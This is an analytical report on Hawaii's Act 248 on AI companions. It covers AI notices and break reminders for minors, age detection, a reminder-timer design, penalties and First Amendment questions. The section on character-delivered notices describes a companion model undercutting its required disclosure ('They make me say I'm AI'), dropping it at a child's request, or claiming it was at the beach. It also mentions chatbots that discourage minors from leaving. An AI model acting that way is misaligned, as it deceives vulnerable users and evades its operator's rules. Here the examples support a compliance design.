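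Failing to identify minors matters more for Hawaii's law. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that no adult-registered account switched to the teen version in repeated tests over many days, even when testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Testers don't use accounts quite as real teenagers do, so the result isn't an error rate. But it shows that a chatbot can respond to a user's stated age while the account settings stay the same.

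Adults whom OpenAI has wrongly moved to the teen version can prove their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. An ID check is harder to fool than a typed birth date, but some people have no ID or don't want to upload one. A selfie is easier to provide, though nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old's face from a 19-year-old's.

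Phones will soon give apps another signal of a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a commentary on California's SB 1119, explains that a separate California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps. California treats a developer who receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. Hawaii has no such rule, but a company that holds a "13 to 15" signal could hardly deny reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. The signal will still be wrong when a child uses a tablet that a parent set up.

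Prediction also produces many false alarms, because most users are adults. Suppose an app has a million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors, and its model flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. The model would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. It would also miss 10,000 minors. These rates are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any model with moderate error rates.

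A two-in-three chance that a user is a minor probably isn't "reasonable certainty". Placing someone in a teen version doesn't prove that the company was certain either, since OpenAI uses its teen version when it is not confident about a user's age. Still, an enforcer would ask why a company was sure enough to restrict a user's conversations but not to show a label. It makes sense to give the minors' notices to every flagged account, since an adult who gets one by mistake loses very little.

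### Choosing between the label and the clock

| | Permanent label | Timed notices |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | One interface element, repeated on every screen where a chat can continue | A server clock, two messages, and rules for pauses and devices |
| **Intrusion** | No interruptions | A message at each session and each hour |
| **Proof of compliance** | Dated screenshots of each version of the app | A log of the notices each known minor received |
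| **Protection** | The AI notice stays in view, with no suggestion to stop | A suggestion to stop every hour, but no AI notice in view between messages |
| **Products without a screen** | Probably unavailable | Available by voice |
| **Likeliest breach** | A screen that hides the label | A late or missing reminder |

A company that only wants to comply will choose the label because it costs less to build and maintain. Once the label is correctly placed, the company doesn't have to time a notice or interpret "session" and "continuous", which the Act leaves undefined.

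The AI label does less than break reminders to protect a child who spends a whole evening in a chat, even if the reminders stop only a small share of long conversations.

For most apps, the best choice is to use both the label and the hourly message. The Act requires only one, so showing a known minor a compliant label satisfies subsection (b) even if a software fault delays the hourly message. A company that relies on timed notices alone has no such backup. A company that also shows the label can test different wording for its reminders or send them at 45 minutes without risking a breach of the notice rules.

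Neither option should take long to build. Google asked senators for a year to prepare for the whole bill, including the parental tools. Those tools and age signals plausibly need months of work, but a fixed line of text does not.

### Text, voice, avatars and toys

In a text app, developers should put the label in the shared component that draws every chat, so that new features include it automatically. They should test the label with the keyboard open, at the largest font size and with a screen reader. Any part of the interface that can't show the label, such as a reply box on the lock screen, should send the user into the app to reply.

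A voice call needs a spoken notice before the companion's greeting, because otherwise the user's first impression comes from a warm, human-sounding voice. The hourly reminder shouldn't interrupt a teenager mid-sentence. If the system prepares the reminder at 55 minutes, it has five minutes to find a pause in the conversation.

A label in the app's header may not be visible when the AI appears as a video avatar. The lifelike face may fill the whole screen, or the user may send the video to a television while the header stays on the phone. The label should therefore be part of the video image. If the avatar speaks, a spoken notice at the start also makes sense, since people watch a face more closely than the text below it.

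A talking toy has to use words its owner understands. For a five-year-old, "I'm a computer, not a person. Let's take a break and play something else" is much clearer than a sentence about artificially generated conversation, and it arguably conveys the same facts. But the Act requires the reminder to state that the conversation is "artificially generated", so a cautious toymaker could have the toy say, "A computer makes up my words." A toy that works without an internet connection also needs its own clock. If two sisters take turns with one toy, it should count their combined time, because it can't reliably tell who is speaking.

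### Why the character should not deliver the notice alone

Writing the notice into the companion's instructions, so that the character delivers it, is a poor way to meet a legal duty, though it takes little work and keeps the story intact.

A language model may not follow an instruction it received hours earlier. It may soften the notice into something like "They make me say I'm AI, but you know what we have." If a girl writes "never mention being a computer again," a model built to please her may well comply. And a companion chatbot may correctly state that it is AI at eight o'clock, then claim at nine that it spent the day at the beach.

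OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to control such behavior through rules. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that it still talked like a friend when teens treated it like a person. It also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made across the mental health conditions the institute tested. Showing a notice at a fixed time is easier than either of these tasks, but a company has no reason to leave it to a model when ordinary code can do it.

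Interface controls can also fail if users can remove them. In the same tests, teens could delete a short prefix to leave the study sessions their parents had scheduled. The product should not give a known minor a button that turns off the label or the reminders.

The interface and the model still need to share information. When a child tells the companion her age, that information should reach the system that sets her account status. When a break reminder appears, the system should notify the model so that the character can answer "Good idea, see you later" and doesn't try to keep her in the chat. A child might be more likely to stop if a favorite character supports the break. For voice products, the safest notice is a fixed recording, played by the system, in a voice different from the character's.

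### A timer for the hourly reminder

The timer below follows a cautious reading of the Act. A pause shorter than 5 minutes changes nothing. After a pause of 5 to 30 minutes, the user sees a new AI notice but the hour keeps running. After 30 minutes or more, the hour starts again. The Act sets none of these cutoffs, and a court could choose others.

```
NOTICE_GAP = 5 minutes     # after this pause, repeat the AI notice
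BREAK_GAP  = 30 minutes    # after this pause, restart the hour
REMIND_AT  = 55 minutes    # leaves five minutes to spare

# The server keeps one record per account, shared by all devices:
# known_minor, last_active, last_device, clock_start, notice_due

on_activity(account, device, now):
    # runs when the user opens the chat, writes or speaks,
    # and when the companion replies in an open chat
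    gap = now - account.last_active      # first use counts as a long gap
    if gap >= BREAK_GAP:
        account.clock_start = now
    if gap >= NOTICE_GAP or device != account.last_device:
        account.notice_due = true
    account.last_active = now
    account.last_device = device
    check(account, now)

every_minute(account, now):
    if now - account.last_active < BREAK_GAP:
        check(account, now)

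on_recognized_as_minor(account, now):
    account.known_minor = true
    account.notice_due = true
    check(account, now)

check(account, now):
    if not account.known_minor or no chat is open:
        return
    if account.notice_due:
        show_ai_notice(account.last_device)
        account.notice_due = false
    if now - account.clock_start >= REMIND_AT:
        show_break_reminder(account.last_device)
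        account.clock_start = now
```

The 15-year-old who chats from 4:00 to 7:20 pm, with a gap from 5:30 to 5:42, gets AI notices at 4:00 and 5:42 and break reminders at 4:55, 5:50 and 6:45. This schedule satisfies the hourly rule whether or not the gap ended her interaction.

If she moves from her phone to a laptop, she sees the AI notice again, but the hour doesn't restart. Switching characters has no effect, because the record belongs to her account.

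The clock runs for every account, though only known minors see its messages. This matters when the company recognizes a minor partway through a conversation. Suppose a girl who registered as an adult begins chatting at 8:00, and at 9:20 the system accepts that she is 14. It immediately shows her the AI notice, and it also shows a break reminder because she has already been chatting for 80 minutes. The Act doesn't clearly require that reminder. The company had no duty toward her as a minor before 9:20, so it could argue that the hour starts then. But waiting until 10:20 would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule.

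A boy might start at 4:00, close the app at 4:50 and come back at 5:05. If this counts as one continuous interaction, his reminder was due at 5:00, so the one he sees on his return is five minutes late. The product could avoid this only by sending a break reminder to his lock screen after he had left the chat, and few enforcers would insist on that.

### Keeping records

The Act doesn't require operators to keep records of their notices, but a company that can't show what its users saw will struggle to answer a complaint. For the label, it should save screenshots of each app version on common screen sizes and record when each version was in use. For timed notices, it needs to log the account number, the type of notice, the wording, the time and confirmation that the device displayed it, because a server record that the notice was sent doesn't prove that anyone could see it.

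The company should also record when it first classified an account as a minor's and on what evidence, because its duties start with that knowledge.

None of this requires keeping the conversation. Even without the conversation, the log shows when a 13-year-old was awake and talking to an AI companion, so few employees should have access to it. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs asked for a clause limiting companies to the data they need to run the service. The final Act has no such clause, although it bars operators from including personal information about users in their annual reports. A careful company would set its own date for deleting the logs.

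### What companies do now

No company appears to have announced a change in response to Act 248. The closest announcement in time was OpenAI's, two days after the governor signed the Act. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) said that teens who spent a long time in ChatGPT would get more frequent break reminders. It mentioned neither Hawaii nor any law, and the interval OpenAI chose between reminders also suggests that Hawaii wasn't the reason.

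That interval is 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). A teenager who chats without stopping would get the first reminder half an hour later than Hawaii requires. OpenAI's rule is better at catching intermittent use, though. Three 35-minute chats with 35-minute gaps between them would trigger its reminder during the last chat but would never trigger the timer above, because each gap restarts the hour.

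ChatGPT's AI notices don't clearly match either of Hawaii's options. OpenAI described "product cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI", which could mean a permanent label. But OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* refers to reminders that "may encourage breaks" and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* describes occasional prompts. An occasional prompt is neither a persistent label nor a notice at the start of every session. The sample pop-up from 2025 would also have failed, because it didn't mention AI. It asked "is this a good time for a break?", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. The pop-up did go beyond Hawaii's rule in one respect, since users apparently had to tap it before continuing.

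OpenAI may not have to comply with the Act. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and its rules for teens work against the simulated relationship that the definition requires. If a court found that the teen version was a companion anyway, adding a fixed notice to the chat window would be the quickest remedy.

OpenAI has released one result for its teen reminders, which Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported from Reuters. In nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. That share is far higher than in the gambling studies, but without similar conversations that had no reminder, we can't tell how many would have ended anyway. Fewer than 2% of teens used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, so a three-hour timer would reach very few. OpenAI's figures don't show how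 many used it for more than one hour straight.

Character.AI instead stopped offering minors open-ended chats, and a company does not need timed notices if no known minor can talk with its companions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end these chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, more than seven months before Act 248. Until then, it limited those users to two hours a day, and the limit was due to fall further. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also tells parents that under-18s can no longer have these chats.

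Minors can still use Character.AI's "stories", which the advocacy group ParentsTogether compared to choose-your-own-adventure books. A story that ends and doesn't ask how the reader feels probably isn't an AI companion. The feature could become one if recurring characters remembered a child from one story to the next and asked about her life.

Age checks are the weak point of this approach. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* described an age-assurance system that combines the company's own tools with outside ones. ParentsTogether found that Character.AI checked existing children's accounts but did not verify age on new adult accounts. A 14-year-old who registers as an adult may have full access to the companions, and only the adult notice rule would protect her. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* covered an earlier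 round of changes that also dealt with disclaimers. A disclaimer that stays on screen in every chat would protect her even if the company did not know her age, and would satisfy the label option if the company later learned it.

Google's testimony to the legislature listed three groups of protections for Gemini users under 18, covering simulated relationships, suicide and self-harm, and inappropriate content. The list did not include an AI notice or a break reminder. If the Act covers this version of Gemini, these protections don't satisfy subsection (b), because keeping a chatbot from claiming feelings doesn't tell a child that it is AI.

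Replika is a clearer case because it is built to be a companion, so its operator must provide either a label or timed reminders to any user it knows is a minor. The same duty would apply to Snapchat's My AI and Meta's chatbots only if they count as companions. In all three products, a fixed, readable line above the chat would make the choice between labels and timers matter much less.

### One design for several states

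A national company can satisfy several states' notice rules with one design, if it takes the strictest part of each:

- a fixed label in every chat: "You're chatting with AI, not a human"
- the same statement at the start of each session
- a reminder at least once an hour that suggests a break and repeats that the conversation is AI-generated and not with a human
- the same notices for every user, whatever their age

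This design takes its hourly interval from Hawaii's law and its coverage of all users from New York's. It also meets the three-hour reminder requirement in California's 2025 law. Eichen and Leong write that SB 1119 repeals that requirement, along with the older law's other rules for known minors, and replaces them with broader duties. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin that July. An hourly reminder should cause no difficulty in the meantime. The design should also satisfy most of the 2027 laws, though a company would need to check each state's wording.

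Unlike California, Hawaii does not exempt stand-alone voice assistants. A smart speaker that counts as a companion under Hawaii's law therefore needs spoken notices there, even if California exempts it.

Notices alone won't be enough for minors after 2026. New York will ban many companion features for them. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut prohibits offering a companion to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions. California will require operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, and a self-declared age would not count as proof under its draft rules. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to meet Colorado's requirements.

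Because of these laws, Hawaii's notices for minors could rarely apply. In California, operators that let children use their products will have to turn off persistent memory by default, and memory is one of the three features in Act 248's definition of an AI companion. A company that offers the same memory-free version everywhere may therefore fall outside that definition, at least until someone turns memory back on. Other companies may follow Character.AI and keep minors out of open-ended chats. The notices would then matter mainly for companies that operate under looser rules in Hawaii and for teenagers who get past the age checks.

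If adults get the minors' notices too, the timer above would interrupt a 40-year-old six times in a six-hour conversation. That spoils a long roleplay, and the repetition could hurt a lonely user who already knows the companion is AI. But the notices also give adults a chance to see how late it is, and they reach teenagers who lied about their age.

Adults would lose much more if a company gave them every restriction meant for minors, including limits on memory, romance and adult content. California lets operators do this to avoid checking ages, but doing so would remove much of what adult users want from companions. It would be better to show everyone the AI label, reserve the restrictions for minors, and let adults change the reminder from every hour to every three hours, New York's interval. Some teenagers will use that setting if it requires no proof of age, but they would still see the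 label.

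## Enforcement and legal challenges

An operator that omits a notice required by Act 248 risks a civil penalty of $500 to $10,000 per violation, but only the state can sue to collect it. Operators could challenge the notice duties under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies deliver a message. The duty to disclose that a companion is AI would probably survive. The duty to remind minors to take breaks is more vulnerable, although letting most operators show a permanent label instead helps the state's case.

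### From a missing notice to a penalty

Subsection (f) of the signed text, Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes any violation of the Act an unfair or deceptive practice under section 480-2. The Act has no penalty of its own, so the fine comes from Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480-3.1 Civil penalty*, which sets it at $500 to $10,000 for each violation and counts each day of violation separately. Either the attorney general or the director of the Office of Consumer Protection can bring the lawsuit.

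Suppose an app that relies on timed notices never reminds a 15-year-old user to take a break. The state would have to prove that the app is an AI companion, that the defendant is its operator, that the operator knew or was reasonably certain the user was a minor, and that the user chatted continuously for more than an hour without a reminder. It would not have to prove that the omission harmed the user or that the operator intended it, so a software bug is no defense, though a judge could consider it when setting the penalty.

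The state can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. Under Hawaii Revised Statutes § 480-15.1, violating such an order brings a further fine of $500 to $10,000, and each day of continued failure to obey a final order is a separate offense. If a label is missing, an order to add it would protect children sooner than a dispute over the size of the fine.

Total fines could rise in two ways, according to the notes on past cases in the Hawaii Revised Statutes. When a person violates section 480-2 while acting for a company they own and run, the court must fine the person and the company separately, so a two-person startup and its founder could each owe a fine. In another case, the attorney general sought up to $10,000 extra for each violation against an elder, which could matter if a company lets elderly customers believe its AI companion is human.

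### What the conference committee removed

The January bill had its own enforcement clause, which let the attorney general seek an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, with a cap of $1,000,000 per operator. The House later gave the Office of Consumer Protection the power to sue as well. The conference committee deleted the clause and gave no reason in its report.

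The state can still sue, because section 480-3.1 already names both officials. In February, the Office of Consumer Protection asked for the bill to refer to chapter 480 to give the office clear authority to act. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General suggested the final wording in its *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), to match other sections of chapter 481B. A defendant could argue that legislators meant to remove the power to sue when they deleted the express mention of it, but then nobody could enforce the Act, and subsection (f) would have almost no purpose.

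Removing the $1,000,000 cap on penalties made the law harsher on companies. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, had told a House committee in March that the cap was "inflated" and would burden small operators most. The final law's maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation is also ten times the amount in the January bill. One hundred violations could therefore bring $1,000,000 in penalties, and further violations would add to that total.

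### How the total depends on counting

Suppose a fault stops an app's break reminders for ten days, and each day 200 known minors chat long enough to be due three reminders each. The table shows what the company might owe, assuming for the January bill that actual damages would be lower than the penalty.

| Counting method | Violations | Penalty under current law | Penalty under the January bill |
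|---|---|---|---|
| One per day | 10 | $5,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 |
| One per user | 200 | $100,000 to $2 million | $200,000 |
| One per user per day | 2,000 | $1 million to $20 million | $1 million, because of the cap |
| One per missed reminder | 6,000 | $3 million to $60 million | $1 million, because of the cap |

Section 480-3.1 counts each day of a violation separately but does not address the number of people affected. Colorado's consumer law, by contrast, treats each consumer or transaction involved as a separate violation, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

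The best reading of Act 248 seems to be one violation per user per day. The Act requires the operator to inform "the user", so failing to inform 200 children is more naturally counted as 200 violations than as one. The state could argue that each missed reminder is a separate violation, since each was due at its own time. But a judge can't go below $500 per violation, so counting that way would make the penalty for this ten-day fault at least $3 million. A judge who thought that excessive would have to count fewer violations.

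The state has counted violations aggressively before. It sued the makers of the blood thinner Plavix over what the drug's label failed to disclose, and the trial court counted 834,012 prescriptions as separate violations at $1,000 each. The Supreme Court of Hawaii vacated the $834 million penalty in 2023, ruling that the trial judge should not have decided before trial that the label mattered to consumers, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The companies appealed again after a new judgment in June 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Hawaii v. Bristol Myers Squibb Co*.

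The first Plavix penalty was overturned because of a dispute about whether the omitted information would have mattered to consumers. That dispute could not arise under Act 248, because failing to give a required notice is a breach whether or not the notice would have mattered to anyone.

An operator that chooses the permanent label over hourly reminders faces less risk if the state counts violations aggressively. If the label disappears for ten days, the state has no missed hourly reminders to count, so the most it could plausibly claim is probably one violation per user per day.

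### The bar on private suits

Parents and users cannot sue to enforce the Act. Under subsection (f), nothing in the new section creates a private right of action or supports one "under any other law".

Without the bar on private suits, individuals probably could have sued. *Hawaii*, a chapter in a guide to state consumer laws, explains that the state's general statute allows private claims and that violations of some other Hawaii laws automatically count as unfair or deceptive practices. Under Hawaii Revised Statutes *§480F-6 Penalties*, the state's check-cashing law expressly gives consumers the usual remedies. In February, Google asked senators to delete the unfair-practice clause because it "constitutes a Private Right of Action". But another clause in the January bill already barred private suits, so the clause Google wanted to remove mainly helped the state.

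Three witnesses objected to the bar on private lawsuits at the House judiciary committee's April hearing. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said it left all enforcement to the attorney general's office, which has limited resources and other priorities. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, said that California, Washington and Oregon allow private suits and that the technology industry had been neutral on those provisions. Jaisimha, who had worked at Amazon and Microsoft, also said that potential liability strongly influences whether a company pays for an expensive safety change. William Caron, a resident, warned that companies might treat an occasional state lawsuit as a cost of doing business.

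Caron also feared that the bar on private suits would protect companies from claims under older laws. Under the House draft at the time, "no person, including a consumer" could bring a private action to enforce the measure, "notwithstanding any other law to the contrary". The final Act omits those words, and subsection (h) preserves duties and remedies under other laws. A mother whose son was harmed could still sue for negligence or a defective product, but she could not base her claim on a missing Act 248 notice. The company would probably object even if she cited the Act only as evidence of what a careful company does.

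Such lawsuits can succeed without a special statute. In testimony, Imua Alliance described a Florida mother's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026.

The bar on private lawsuits is defensible for the notice duties, because a family could rarely prove that a missed reminder caused an injury. If the law offered a fixed sum without proof of injury, lawyers could bring a huge case over a faulty timer, even though the Act never defines a session. The bar is harder to defend for the duties on sexual content and suicide, because a violation may seriously harm one child and the state may never hear of it. Lawmakers could have let injured users sue for their actual losses under those duties alone.

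### How the state would find a breach

In February, the Office of Consumer Protection asked legislators for money to hire a technologist who could explain AI systems to its lawyers, assess technical evidence and help draft subpoenas. In March it requested $450,000 for a technologist, an attorney and an investigator, and it repeated the request in April. The attorney general's office also asked for money for both agencies but did not name an amount. The Act appropriates no money, so any new funding would have to come from elsewhere in the state's budget.

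The annual reports won't help much with enforcing these duties. They cover crisis referrals and protocols, not AI notices or breaks, and the Act lets them include "only the information listed". The conference committee also redirected the reports from the department that includes the Office of Consumer Protection to the Behavioral Health Administration.

The state would therefore depend on complaints, its own tests, and tips from employees or researchers. A missing label is easy to photograph, but few people would notice a missing break reminder. Children are unlikely to complain about not being interrupted, and a parent would have to know that the app uses timed notices, that the company knows the child's age, and that the child chatted for more than an hour.

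Without special expertise, an investigator could open an account with a teenager's birth date and chat for 65 minutes to check whether the notices for minors appear. Missing notices would not prove a violation by themselves, because the investigator is an adult and the operator owes these notices only to minors, but they would justify a subpoena for records showing what real teenagers saw. The general AI notice is simpler to test, because that duty depends on what a reasonable person of any age would believe.

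The technologist would be most useful when a company denies knowing a user's age. The evidence might be an age-prediction score in an advertising database or a child's remark to the chatbot, and the state's lawyers would need to know where to look and what the score meant.

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI's owner was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), which described a shift from inquiries to enforcement. Records that come out in another state's case could also show Hawaii how the same app treats minors.

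### The test for required disclosures

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. When a state makes a company deliver a particular message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would serve that interest.

Courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose facts to customers. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the ad to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and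 is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The Supreme Court showed the limits of this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. California required licensed centers to post a notice about state programs that included abortion. The court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about services the state offered and abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. Although this disclosure was factual and about the centers themselves, the court also rejected this requirement, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and required its own wording in large type and, in some places, many languages.

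### The Colorado ruling on notices to minors

The closest recent case is *NetChoice v. Weiser*. It concerned a Colorado law that required social media companies to give users under 18 research-based information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A company could design its own notice or use a pop-up. The pop-up had to appear when a user had spent an hour on the platform in a day or was using it between 10 pm and 6 am, and then repeat at least every 30 minutes.

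In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked Colorado's law before it took effect. Judge William Martínez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks. But he found that the required messages were not commercial speech, because they did not advertise anything or refer to a particular product, and the companies had no economic reason to deliver them. The messages also required companies to give an opinion on a disputed social and scientific question. He therefore applied strict scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* standard.

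The law probably failed that test because Colorado could have informed minors itself or encouraged companies to do so voluntarily. The state replied that a message works better at the moment of use, but it offered no evidence. The judge added that even a real advantage might be too small to justify the law.

Colorado appealed, with support from 43 other states and the District of Columbia, as Curley (2026) reported in *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups sided with NetChoice, arguing that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had filed a brief against the law.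 The order blocking the law therefore stands, but no appeals court has ruled on its reasoning.

A Colorado trial court's decision does not bind courts in Hawaii, but it is still relevant there because Judge Martínez relied heavily on two 2024 decisions that federal trial judges in Hawaii must follow. Those decisions came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Hawaii. They blocked parts of California laws that required companies to report on risks to children and on how they handle contentious content.

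### Whether Hawaii can require "this is AI"

The AI notice is much easier to defend than Colorado's message because it states a fact about the operator's own product, and nobody seriously disputes that a chatbot is software. A notice that the companion has no feelings would be harder to defend, because people argue about whether AI could be conscious. The Act doesn't require operators to address sentience, which leaves a gap in its protection but keeps the notice uncontroversial.

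The burden is small too. Hawaii does not prescribe exact wording, and one line on the screen leaves plenty of room for the conversation.

Subsection (a) fits *Zauderer* especially well because it applies only when a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human. Subsection (b) covers known minors even if nobody could make that mistake, so the state would need another justification. It could argue that some children are confused about what a chatbot is and that a simple rule protects them better than a case-by-case test. The evidence for this is limited. The legislature's findings cite no specific studies, and the complaint that inspired the bill was about sexual and violent messages, not a child who thought a chatbot was human. A challenger would argue that the problem is hypothetical, as in *NIFLA*.

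A challenger could also argue that *Zauderer* does not apply because the AI notice is not commercial speech. A judge might agree under the factors in the Colorado ruling. The notice refers to a particular product, but it isn't an advertisement, and a company that wants its companion to seem real has no economic reason to show it.

That argument would also apply to most required product warnings, because few sellers have an economic reason to print an unwelcome fact on a package. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court said it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit declined to block a rule in Berkeley, California, that made phone shops tell customers about federal limits on exposure to radio waves. A notice that the user is talking with AI is less contentious than a message about brain development or radiation.

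Even under strict scrutiny, Hawaii would have a stronger argument than Colorado did. A state can run its own campaign about social media and health, but only the operator can tell a particular child, during the conversation, that the "friend" messaging her is software.

FIRE, a free-speech group, has criticized New York chatbot laws that require reminders that a companion is AI, and compared them with social media laws. But NetChoice, which challenged Colorado's law, told Hawaii legislators that AI disclosure was one of several "thoughtful policy concepts" in the bill. NetChoice could still sue, but its statement makes the AI notice an unlikely first target.

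### Whether Hawaii can require "take a break"

A court could easily hold that the "take a break" part of the hourly message falls outside *Zauderer*, which covers factual information, because advice can't be true or false. The rest of the message, the statement that AI generates the conversation, is as factual as the permanent label.

Hawaii's rule is milder than Colorado's in that the operator doesn't have to make any claim about health or explain why a break would be good. A judge might see the reminder as a minor safety instruction, like advice to rest during a long drive. But the rule still requires a company to discourage customers from using a lawful product, and NetChoice objects to that kind of message.

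The state's best defense of the break reminder in court is that most operators don't have to give it. Because of an "or" in the law, an app with a screen can show the AI label and never mention a break. In Colorado, by contrast, companies could choose their own wording, but every choice had to convey the state's health warning.

That defense does not work for a product without a screen. The maker of a talking toy, for example, probably can't use the label, so it has to tell users it knows are minors to take a break. That company would be the best one to challenge the rule, and it could ask the court to stop the state from enforcing the break requirement against voice-only products. Getting the rule struck down for everyone would be harder, because a company would have to show that the rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its valid ones.

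If strict scrutiny applied, the break reminder would probably fail. A court could see the screen-time tools that Hawaii already requires as a less restrictive method, and the state would have little evidence that the reminder works. In the most comparable studies, messages that people could dismiss stopped very few people. The Supreme Court has written that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goal, a passage that Judge Martínez quoted against Colorado.

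Act 248 has a severability clause, which lets a court remove an invalid provision and keep the rest. If a judge found the reminder to take a break invalid, the judge could strike those words and leave an hourly statement that the conversation is AI-generated.

### Limits on what a companion may say

The attorney general's February warning about regulating speech by its content concerned restrictions on chatbots' replies. The office did not object to either notice duty. In its testimony, it gave "simulate emotional dependence" as an example of a vague phrase and asked for a definition of "sexually objectify". The Act omits the first phrase and defines the second almost exactly as the office proposed.

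The conference committee later added a ban on replies that discourage known minors from leaving. A court would have to examine what a companion said to decide whether it broke this rule, which invites the same objection the attorney general raised in February. The rule also has no "reasonable measures" qualification. It is probably more vulnerable to a legal challenge than either notice duty, although protecting children from manipulation is a strong reason for it.

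Legal disputes over chatbots depend heavily on whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred private injury claims against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Critics of such claims also point to users' right to receive information. This dispute matters less for Act 248's notices, because the company itself has to deliver them whether or not the chatbot's replies count as speech.

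The CCIA called SB 3001 and a separate Hawaii social media bill constitutionally troubling together, but its specific First Amendment objections were to the social media bill. Its complaint about SB 3001 was that the definition covered too many ordinary tools. Most of NetChoice's objections were also to provisions that lawmakers later changed, such as limits on targeted advertising. An industry lawsuit against the final Act would need to raise narrower objections.

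### Where and when a company could sue

A company that waits for Hawaii to sue may lose the chance to have a federal judge hear its First Amendment argument. According to the notes to section 480-3.1, a federal appeals court refused in 2020 to interfere with a state lawsuit over drug marketing, although the drug companies claimed that the lawsuit violated their First Amendment rights. The court treated the lawsuit as similar to a criminal prosecution, which federal courts generally leave to state courts. The company could still raise its First Amendment argument as a defense in state court.

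NetChoice often sues early. Minnesota's law requiring warnings on social media was on hold at the start of July 2026 (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). In its complaint, NetChoice (2026) relied on the Colorado ruling and quoted *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about limits on what licensed counselors may say, for the principle that officials may neither command nor silence speech. Minnesota replied that there was "little risk" of discouraging speech (MediaPost, 2026, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*).

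On 13 November NetChoice also sued New York over warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). If an appeals court rules on either law, how it treats messages that discourage use will matter for Hawaii's break reminder. A ruling against a health warning would be much weaker authority against the AI notice than against the reminder.

### Federal law

Congress can override state laws on AI, but a president can't repeal them by executive order. Caron told senators in March that opponents might cite President Trump's December 2025 order asserting federal control over AI regulation, and said that the order's legality was uncertain. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required officials' proposal to Congress to leave lawful state protections for children in place. Hawaii's notices for minors fit that exception well, but the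 general AI notice does not. To challenge either, the Justice Department would still need to identify a federal statute or constitutional rule that the Act violated.

Existing federal statutes don't seem to give operators a defense. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act blocks inconsistent state rules on collecting personal information from children under 13, but a company can show an AI label without collecting any. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. That defense would probably fail because an operator's failure to identify its own product as AI is not someone else's content.
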